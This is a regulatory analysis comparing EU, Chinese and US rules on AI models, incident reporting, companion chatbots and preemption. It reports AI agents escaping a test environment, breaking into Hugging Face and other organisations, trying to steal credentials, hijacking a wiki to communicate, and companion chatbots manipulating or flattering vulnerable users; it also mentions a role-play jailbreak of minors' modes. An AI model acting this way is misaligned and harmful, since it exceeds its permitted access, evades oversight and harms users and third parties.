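| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child abuse material; older services must mark AI-generated content |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products put on the market after this date |
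| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order changes and, as a last resort, take the model off the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million euros, far above any maximum in the American state laws.

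The simplification package also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most services whose provider developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, but a national authority would supervise a booking assistant that a travel firm built on OpenAI's model. For the services it supervises, the Office can inspect company premises in the EU, order access to a system and impose daily penalties until a company cooperates. It must publish its decisions against companies and name the companies, unlike the American states' incident summaries, which omit the names.

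These powers do little to ensure supply. EU institutions wanted access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and a Commission spokesman said the Office's new powers would secure it "if needed", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Officials could then test Mythos, but the Act would not oblige Anthropic to offer it to a European hospital that wanted to find security flaws in its own systems.

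### The RubyGems incident

In May 2026 RubyGems, a public registry of software written in Ruby, suspended new registrations because of apparent malicious activity (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). Four months later, independent researchers blamed OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports their finding that the agents had flooded the registry with 2,000 packages and tried to steal API keys, the credentials that give software access to a service.

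OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, anyone who develops a model with systemic risk must promptly tell the AI Office about "serious incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* shows how much depends on the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

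- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models after ChatGPT's release. "Property" appears to mean physical objects. Nobody has reported physical damage at RubyGems, so the incident was probably not serious under this definition. The same goes for the worse attack of July 2026, in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems after escaping a test environment.

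The Commission therefore reads the definition more widely. Its guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches", such as cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, and the Code of Practice contains similar wording. The Institute argues that this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. That seems right, since a model that copies itself out of a secure environment is the attacker. But the guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and they do not specify when a breach is serious.

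The table applies both readings to three incidents. In the third, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other.

| Incident | Literal definition | Commission's reading | Reported to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably not serious | Probably serious | Yes |
| RubyGems | Probably not serious | Arguable, especially if the agents obtained credentials | No |
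| German wiki | Not serious | Doubtful | Accounts conflict |

Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when it arrived. The date matters because the agents took over the wiki in the spring.

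Signatories of the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and other serious harm within 15, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A developer that monitors its agents badly therefore gets more time to report. The Code counters this by requiring signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

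Internal deployment creates a second gap, because the Act mainly covers models that a developer has put on the EU market. An internal OpenAI model, "not intended for public release", caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, was also involved. The Institute thinks the Act covers the whole incident, including the internal model's part, because Sol was involved. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

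The Institute wants the AI Office to confirm that attacks by models count as reportable incidents, and to extend reporting to near misses that reveal a greater risk and to internal models whose actions affect the EU. It also suggests more lenient treatment for developers who report everything, as aviation regulators do. This makes sense, since OpenAI received more scrutiny for the incident it disclosed than it would have if nobody had discovered it. The Office would need a clear threshold for near misses, or it might receive tens of thousands of reports about harmless events. California's definition of an incident has a similar gap, and its governor has ordered officials to recommend a wider one that would cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

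The AI Office has begun to use its powers. In October it questioned OpenAI about Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Formal proceedings might open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). They could produce the first official ruling on what a developer must report.

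### Companion chatbots under three European laws

The incident rules would rarely help someone who becomes dependent on a companion chatbot. DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the Paris university SciencesPo, and BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, examined this problem in a 2026 report. Over six weeks in December and January, testers posed as three vulnerable users in conversations of about half an hour. "Mark" wanted a girlfriend and used Replika, "Maya" described an abusive relationship to a therapist character on Character.AI, and "Anna", a minor, talked to Snapchat's My AI.

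Replika drifted into romance although Mark had left it in "friend" mode. It offered paid upgrades at emotional or sexual moments, and when he said he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings, though it did send helpline numbers when he mentioned suicide. Maya's therapist character sometimes claimed to be a professional and sometimes denied it, promised confidentiality, and did not refer her to child protection services when she mentioned a child in the violent home. My AI had the strongest safeguards and refused romantic talk with Anna, but it sometimes ended distressing conversations abruptly.

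Age checks were weak too. Character.AI and My AI rejected a tester who gave an age below their limit but then accepted the same email address when the tester gave a higher age; only Replika blocked the address.

Each persona used only one chatbot, so the test cannot show whether My AI is safer than Replika or whether Anna raised easier subjects. The testers also improvised instead of following a script. Still, it is a problem if a therapist character promises secrecy to an abused woman, even occasionally.

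Three laws might apply. The AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under the Commission's guidelines, the test is what the product is designed to do, so the ban can apply even if the company did not mean to manipulate anyone. The ban covers psychological harm, but DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC think that requiring "significant" harm allows manipulation until it leads to something like addiction or self-harm. A second ban in the Act protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Grief and ordinary loneliness do not qualify, although companion chatbots appeal particularly to grieving and lonely people.

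The report goes too far when it claims that the design of companion chatbots itself violates the first ban. Memory and a warm tone can make a chatbot pleasant without seriously harming most of its users. A regulator would have a better case against a specific technique, such as offering a subscription just when a lonely user is most attached.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data, and normally explicit consent for sensitive data such as health information. Replika treats users as consenting when they choose to share something sensitive. According to the report, it is doubtful that this consent is valid when the user is distressed and the product encourages them to confide in it. The report also finds that Replika's privacy policy contradicts itself. The policy rules out the company's "legitimate interests" as a basis for using message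 content, but relies on that basis to train safety algorithms on parts of messages.

Data law has had some effect here. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner, Luka, 5 million euros for processing users' data without a proper legal basis, and for its inadequate privacy policy and poor age checks. But such a fine concerns users' data, so a company could correct all three faults and still sell a chatbot that makes people dependent.

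The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading or aggressive selling. It would probably cover the therapist character's claims and might cover Character.AI's old slogan, "AI that feels alive". Regulators usually judge a practice by its effect on a reasonably informed "average consumer", or on an average member of a vulnerable group if the company could foresee that the practice would particularly affect that group. According to the report, the directive is outdated because it was written for advertisements and sales and is poorly suited to designs that deepen attachment over months.

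The Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design, unfair personalisation and "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The report recommends that the Act ban addictive features outright and stop AI from impersonating licensed professionals. A ban on daily rewards for talking to a chatbot would be easy to enforce because an inspector can see them in the app, but a rule against excessive warmth would be much harder to write. Parliament and the member states must agree on the text, so any new duties are probably years away.

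### Compensation for defective software

Regulators' fines go to public budgets, but someone injured by a chatbot may soon be able to seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive expressly treats software as a product, even if customers only reach it over the internet. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product.

Suppose a pensioner in Lyon asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together. It says yes, and she spends a week in hospital. She would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the company was careless. If she has a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect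 or link is likely. The company cannot exclude this liability in its terms, and the model's developer may also be liable if the model was a defective component. These rules would solve much of the evidence problem that the Ada Lovelace Institute found in Britain.

The company's best defence may be that the pensioner relied on bad information, not a defective product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a reader had a toxic reaction after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the revised directive's preamble also says that information is not a product. The pensioner could reply that the software generated the answer itself and should have detected a dangerous combination. That is a good argument, but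 no court has yet ruled on it.

The revised directive covers death, injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, damage to private property and the loss of private data. DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC are therefore too sweeping when they say that product liability leaves out psychological harm. A user of an AI companion who develops a diagnosed depression could claim, but one who only becomes lonelier could not. The tenant in Lyon whom a chatbot misled about her lease is also excluded, because her loss is purely financial.

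The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and announced it would withdraw in February 2025, might have helped her. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including those for financial loss. The tenant would still have had to prove that the company breached a relevant duty of care, but the court could then in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the wrong answer. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. BEUC wants a new law that imposes liability without fault. For now, her chances depend on French law, and a tenant in Dublin with the same loss might fare differently.

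### Whether the rules are too heavy

In the preamble to its simplification package, the EU calls the burden of complying with the AI Act "heavier than expected" and blames late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It warns that keeping the original date for duties on high-risk AI systems could significantly increase costs, but gives no figure. The warning does not concern the duties on frontier models.

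Europeans have also had to wait for some products. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after Britain and the United States, because the Irish data protection authority wanted more information. Meta postponed its assistant in 2024 after the same regulator objected to its plans for training on users' posts. Apple held back its AI features that year and blamed EU competition rules. These delays support the complaint that European digital law as a whole is burdensome, but they are weak evidence against the AI Act, whose duties on models did not yet apply. The Bard delay also had some benefit, since Google changed the chatbot's privacy information and controls before the European launch.

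Supporters of the Act can reply that its strictest model duties fall on a few large companies, and that much of the Code resembles what those companies already did voluntarily. Smaller firms get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. Postponement also has a drawback, because a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool in 2026 will not have the high-risk protections that would otherwise have applied from August.

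The complaint is more convincing when it comes from a small company that builds such a hiring tool on a rented model. It may have to satisfy both a data protection authority and an AI regulator while relying on technical standards that are late and a model it cannot inspect. The extra 16 months will help only if the standards arrive well before December 2027.

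## China: registration and supervision of public AI services

China's main law on chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It regulates the service that the public uses, whichever model it runs on, whereas the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for models and for the systems built on them. In practice, a company has to register a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching it.

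### Which services the Measures cover

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or a programming interface. They expressly exclude developing or using the technology without offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). A bank that runs a model only for its own staff does not have to register it, and neither does a laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house.

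A draft would have required every public provider to apply for a security assessment before launch. The final version requires one only for services with "public opinion attributes" or the ability to mobilise society. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that this generally covers all chatbots and image generators open to the public, though the boundary is unclear. A booking assistant that only quotes fares might fall outside the requirement, but a cautious travel firm would probably register anyway.

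### Two filings before launch

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement for generative AI. The algorithm filing goes to the central CAC and describes what the algorithm does and how the company controls it. ChinaTalk calls this filing largely a formality. The generative AI filing goes through the CAC's provincial office and is much harder, because officials test the model themselves over several rounds.

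To prepare for those tests, a provider can assess its service against a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The provider must sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It must respect copyright and get people's consent before training on their personal information. At least 90% of the trained model's answers must be free of 31 listed risks before any filter is applied. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

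American consumer law does not specify how often a chatbot may go wrong, so China's published minimum of 90% is an advance. But it applies to the average across all risks. Suppose testers ask a homework chatbot 1,000 questions, 40 of them about dieting. If it recommends starvation all 40 times and answers everything else well, it scores 96% and passes, unless the officials who test it notice the pattern. It would fail if each serious risk had a separate minimum.

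Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and other developers helped write the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET is unsure whether the government can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

Estimates of how long registration takes come mostly from consultants. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* puts the algorithm filing at up to 40 working days. The generative AI filing probably takes longer, since Tech Jacks Solutions says preliminary talks add one to three months before formal submission. Both firms sell help with the process, so they have little reason to understate its difficulty.

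### More than a thousand registered services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办) had registered 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). It added 133 of them in September and October. At the end of 2024 there were 302, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*.

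Companies that build on a registered model through its programming interface follow a simpler procedure at the CAC's local office, which 955 apps and features had completed. They must prominently display the model's name and registration number. A customer of a Chinese travel firm could therefore find out which model was behind the booking assistant, whereas the customer with the 800-pound fare had no obvious way to do so.

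Foreign companies also register. Apple, which held back its AI features in Europe in 2024, completed a Chinese filing for its tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline in *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), from the business news outlet 第一财经.

A government can evidently impose conditions on the supply of chatbots and still have a crowded market. But the figures don't measure the burden on applicants, because the notices count only the successful ones and leave out, for example, a startup that gave up after the third round of testing.

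### Duties after launch

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (full text in AGORA) make a provider responsible, as the producer of the content, for what its service generates. American and European providers' terms of service instead make the user responsible for the chatbot's output.

If a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report the matter to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn the user or restrict or end their access, and it must also keep records and report the violation. Providers must label generated images and video. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, cites a mandatory technical standard for this labelling, GB 45438-2025. Providers must also run a complaints channel and respond within a published time.

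One article of the Measures requires providers to keep the service safe, stable and continuous. None of the three American companies promises its American consumers that much. But the article sets no notice period for withdrawing a model, and the Measures contain no formula for compensation. A tenant in Shanghai who renewed her lease because of a wrong answer could complain to the provider or the regulator, but she would have to rely on general civil or consumer law to recover the money.

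### Rules for companion services

China has national rules for companion chatbots, whereas American states have each written their own. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic interactive services", which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

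The table sets out the main duties, based on a full Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| Situation | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| A user signs up | Ask for age and, where needed, a guardian or emergency contact |
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user of the time, and again every two hours |
| Signs of dependence | Show a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI |
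| Extreme emotion | Calm the user and encourage them to seek help |
| Clear signs of suicide or self-harm, or a major financial loss | Intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact |
| The user is under 18 | Offer no virtual partners or relatives; switch to a minors' mode with time limits and parental controls |
| The user is under 14 | Get a parent's consent for any other companion service |
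| The user asks to leave | Stop promptly, without trying to prolong the conversation |
| The service closes | Tell users beforehand if possible |

Providers may not make dependence a goal of the service, or flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Carnegie Endowment (2026), commenting on the draft, saw this as a significant move beyond internet content controls towards wider social risks. *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), a column in the Legal Daily (法治日报), explains that messages that are each acceptable can add up to emotional manipulation, so a regulator has to look at how the company designed the product. Megan Garcia made a similar complaint in Florida.

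The duty to contact someone is also stricter than California's crisis referrals. Under such a duty, the provider might have alerted Sewell Setzer's mother. But it has a serious drawback for adults, who may not want their families to know what they told a chatbot. If they expect the provider to call, they may stop confiding in the chatbot or give a false number. Maya, the persona in the European test who described an abusive relationship, might well have named her partner as the emergency contact.

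A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the provider has done this, and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Enforcing the assessment through app stores takes little effort, since a regulator can supervise a few stores more easily than hundreds of small companies.

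Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if the breach harms someone's life or health. A large company would worry much more about an order to stop the service.

### Whether minors are better protected

*AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (何, 2026), published the day before the companion rules took effect, reports a test of ten companion apps by the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. All ten had a minors' mode, but only two verified age and none fully blocked intimate role-play. Several characters refused to be the boyfriend of a tester who had said they were a minor, but played the role after the tester typed a stage direction saying that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other. The apps assessed each request separately and did not keep track of the relationship.

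The apps had another day to comply, so the test is better evidence of the difficulty than of lawbreaking. 钟 (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, later found that several apps had started requiring users who said they were adults to enter their real name, national identity number and an emergency contact. Some locked minors out between 10 pm and 6 am. A commentary by the state news agency Xinhua (新华网), *恪守向上向善 AI产业方能行稳致远* (2026), mentions platforms that had withdrawn their AI agent features, possibly because they decided that compliance was not worth the trouble.

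Identity checks, however, do not help much when a child can use an adult's identity. A month after the rules took effect, the Beijing News described a girl in her final year of middle school who had three adult accounts and one minor's account on a companion app (新京报's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026)). The adult accounts offered her mostly romantic stories and had no time limit.

Yao Rong, a professor of education at East China Normal University whom 钟 interviewed, says that reminders and a minors' mode are not enough to show that a platform has done its duty. Yao thinks a regulator should also ask whether the design encourages dependence and whether the company acts when it finds a risk. That is the right test, but it is much harder to apply than checking that those features exist.

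### What Chinese researchers think the companion rules lack

Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, legal scholars at Xiamen University, argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) that the companion rules' central definitions need work and that the rules do not make clear who is responsible. They propose separate duties for companies that serve users directly and those that do so indirectly. This matters for a small companion app on a rented model, because the app company can add a two-hour reminder but may be unable to stop the model from flattering people.

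They also object that the rules identify vulnerable users only by age, and they would take mental state into account too. The special protections are for minors and the elderly, so a severely depressed man of 30 gets only the general ones. The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people has a similar gap for the grieving and the lonely. Protecting people on the basis of mental state would require a company to work out who is depressed, and many users would rather it did not have such sensitive information.

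Finally, Dong and Wang want risks tested in advance. The rules already require a safety assessment before launch, but it mostly checks whether the company has safeguards and procedures, not how the chatbot behaves over weeks of conversation. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute also wants more detailed supervision and supporting standards, according to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026).

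### Political control

The system also controls political speech. The 2023 Measures require generated content to uphold "socialist core values" and ban content that incites subversion of the state. The companion rules list such content first among their prohibitions, ahead of content that encourages suicide. They also prohibit "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of history that challenge the Communist Party's version.

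Testing before launch lets officials check how a chatbot discusses the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The technical standard calls for more accurate answers but measures accuracy partly by "mainstream perception", which is a poor guide to history in a country that censors it. The duty to report illegal use is also more troubling where drafting a political leaflet might be a crime.

Another country could copy the registration numbers, sampling limits and app-store checks but not the list of banned subjects. A health ministry could use them to test chatbots for dangerous medical advice. But any government that can block a chatbot until officials approve its answers will be tempted to use that power to suppress criticism of itself. In the United States, such a system would probably also face a First Amendment challenge. A safer version would limit the tests to named physical or financial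 harms and let companies appeal to a court.

China publishes the standard, while the American government withheld its framework after using executive discretion to stop Claude Fable 5. But ChinaTalk describes public information about the two filings as piecemeal, and a company that has read the 90% limit may still not know why officials want another round of tests.

### Models that are not offered to the public

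The 2023 Measures exclude models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not require registration of a Chinese equivalent of the internal OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. The exclusion sensibly lets a university run an experiment without a filing, but it covers any non-public model regardless of how dangerous it is, even one that can attack a hospital's computers.

Even for public services, the standard's numerical limits concern the content of training data and answers. An agent could steal passwords without writing anything a censor would object to. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* observes that the earlier Chinese rules gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents.

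Ethics rules that ten departments issued in spring 2026 may narrow the gap. Latham & Watkins report that organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work, and that some high-risk work also needs expert review. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 et al., 2026) describes the rules as turning abstract principles into procedures that others can check. These duties could apply before any product exists. However, the high-risk work that Latham & Watkins mention affects people's behaviour, emotions or health, so a model with unusual hacking ability probably would not need expert review.

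Some Chinese experts want further safeguards, including testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, recommends this testing. Developers would also set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the report, though it does not represent their companies' positions.

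Qiao and colleagues also assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They did not rank the countries, so the finding does not show how China compares with the others. Their proposal would still leave a model untested while its developer used it only for research, unless regulators counted internal use as deployment.

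## The Great American AI Act: dividing development from use

The US Congress has not yet passed a law governing frontier models, and much of the debate there is about whether federal law should override state law (preemption). The most detailed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published for comment on 4 June 2026. It would suspend state laws on developing AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how companies offer and use the models.

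### Earlier attempts to stop state AI laws

In 2025 Congress considered a much broader ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the ban would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit" or "restrict" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It was to last ten years, later cut to five, and offered almost nothing in place of the suspended laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promised to bring the idea back, according to the Center for American Progress (2025).

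President Trump then acted without Congress. In November 2025 he called for "one Federal Standard", and a month later he signed an executive order that aimed for a "minimally burdensome" one (WLF 2026, a Washington Legal Foundation blog). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked through federal agencies. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and led to the FTC's draft policy statement on deception.

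The order also asked for a legislative proposal, which the White House published in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the proposal's description of AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon", which states should not regulate. States would keep their general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers.

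The order has not stopped states from legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer.

### What the draft would require

The Great American AI Act divides development from use roughly as the White House does, but it would also impose federal duties on developers. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that the Act copies some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's SB 53. The Act also keeps SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue, and its duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. The table shows where the draft differs from the state laws.

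| | State frontier laws | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer covered | Any developer of a frontier model | Revenue above $50 million |
| Theft of a model's weights, with nobody hurt | No report required | Report probably required |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls | Report required if this materially raises catastrophic risk | Not listed as an incident |
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days |
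| Independent audit | Illinois only, every year | Every six months |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million per day of violation |

The audit is the biggest change. According to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the auditors would be licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests models by agreement with developers. They would check whether a developer follows its framework, as auditors in Illinois will, and also whether the framework is good enough.

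A large developer that went 90 days without an auditor could owe $90 million, which is 18% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. But Bullock finds no clear penalty for a developer that hires an auditor, opens its files and then ignores the findings. Auditors would also be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, so they would have less to fear from approving a bad one.

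Employees who report problems would get less protection than in California or Illinois. The draft protects those who report a violation of federal AI law, with double back pay if the company retaliates, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. Trahan's office has indicated that it may fix this gap and the audit penalties.

One provision on supply would require large developers to give the maintainers of widely used, critical open-source software access to their models for finding security flaws. When Anthropic first restricted Mythos, it decided itself who could use the model for this. But the summary mentions no limits on the export powers that Commerce used against Fable 5, so a company that received a similar letter would be no better protected.

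The suspension of state law covers more companies than the federal duties do. A startup with $40 million in revenue could train a frontier model without having to report to the federal government, and no state could enforce a law aimed at how it trained the model.

### Three rules on either side of the line

The draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Its definition of development, quoted by Bullock, covers what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States would keep generally applicable laws, ordinary claims such as negligence, and laws on what happens at or after deployment. Under the draft, Megan Garcia could still have sued Character.AI, and Florida could still accuse OpenAI of false advertising.

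A state rule that developers must publish a safety framework falls on the development side, since a framework mostly describes how the company tests a model and decides to release it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office saying that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. The draft does not distinguish between federalizing these laws and preempting them. However, a state might argue that it can still demand incident reports about a model already on sale, because those incidents happen after deployment.

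A rule that chatbots must tell users they are machines governs the use of AI rather than its development. A travel firm that rents the model behind its booking assistant cannot retrain that model, but it can comply by putting a notice above the assistant.

A rule that requires a chatbot to respond safely to a suicidal user is the difficult case. California's duty to refer such users to a crisis service probably survives, because a company can meet it with a filter that scans each message and displays a hotline number.

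A state might instead forbid a chatbot to encourage suicide at any point in a long conversation. A filter that reads one message at a time would probably have let through the chatbot's last reply to Sewell Setzer, which looked harmless out of context. To comply, the company might have to retrain the model to detect what he meant. It is unclear whether the state would then be regulating a service or the development of a model.

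Bullock thinks a court would look at the law's effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law prevented states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption by writing a training rule as a rule about selling chatbots. Bullock accepts that the federal meat statute's wording was broader, and thinks courts could rule either way on the chatbot laws.

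*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, objects that he repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft refers to the development of an AI model. The draft defines a model as a set of learned numbers and expressly preserves state laws on any "system, product, or service" built from one. The reply uses as a test case Idaho's chatbot law, which requires disclosures, a procedure for suicidal users and safety measures for minors. A company can meet all of these requirements with filters, account settings and instructions to the model.

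The reply is right about Idaho and probably about most state AI laws, which concern products. It is less convincing about a rule that no filter can satisfy, where it describes the answer as not obvious. A court would need evidence of what filters can do, which changes quickly. It might strike down a rule in 2027 and uphold the same rule in 2029 because filters had improved.

The technology makes development and use harder to separate. Many filters are small AI models, so a duty to install one may require somebody to train a model. Developers also retrain models after release. A state could say that ordering a company to repair a chatbot already on sale regulates conduct after deployment, but the company could answer that the repaired version is a new model it has not yet deployed.

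ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) goes further than Bullock by treating retraining as the only way to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. That claim is too strong, because developers can also add classifiers, as Anthropic did to block Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. ARI also says that deployers have no access to a model's weights, which is untrue of companies that run open-weight models.

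Congress could settle much of this by adding one sentence that either lists the state laws it means to suspend or exempts child safety laws. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, who supports the draft, says in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft preserves states' ability to protect children. If the sponsors agree with her, they could add the exemption without giving up anything they want.

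### One national standard

Obernolte and Trahan argue in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that a national law would cover people in states that have passed no AI laws and give companies one set of rules. They write that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough" because developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. Under their proposal, state attorneys general could still receive incident reports and go to court. Houchin adds that fifty different state laws would help China.

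A single set of rules would save companies little on complying with the frontier laws, which are already nearly the same. A better argument for a single set is that federal agencies have more capacity than states do to write and enforce detailed rules. Bullock points out that Illinois gives no agency explicit power to write such rules for its audits, and Bullock expects auditors there to compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for auditors and revoke their licences. It could also require companies' frameworks to be better. Bullock describes xAI's framework as cursory, though it appears to satisfy California law.

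All of this depends on the Commerce Department's willingness to carry it out, and Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. CAISI would receive $100 million a year for three years, but according to Roll Call its powers would end three years after the draft became law. If the first audits took a year to begin, they would run for about two years before Congress had to renew those powers.

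OpenAI also wants a national standard. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* praises what the company calls "reverse federalism", in which states converge on a common framework that Congress can then adopt.

### The objections

Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft within two days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state lawmakers feared losing their power to deal with AI's worst effects.

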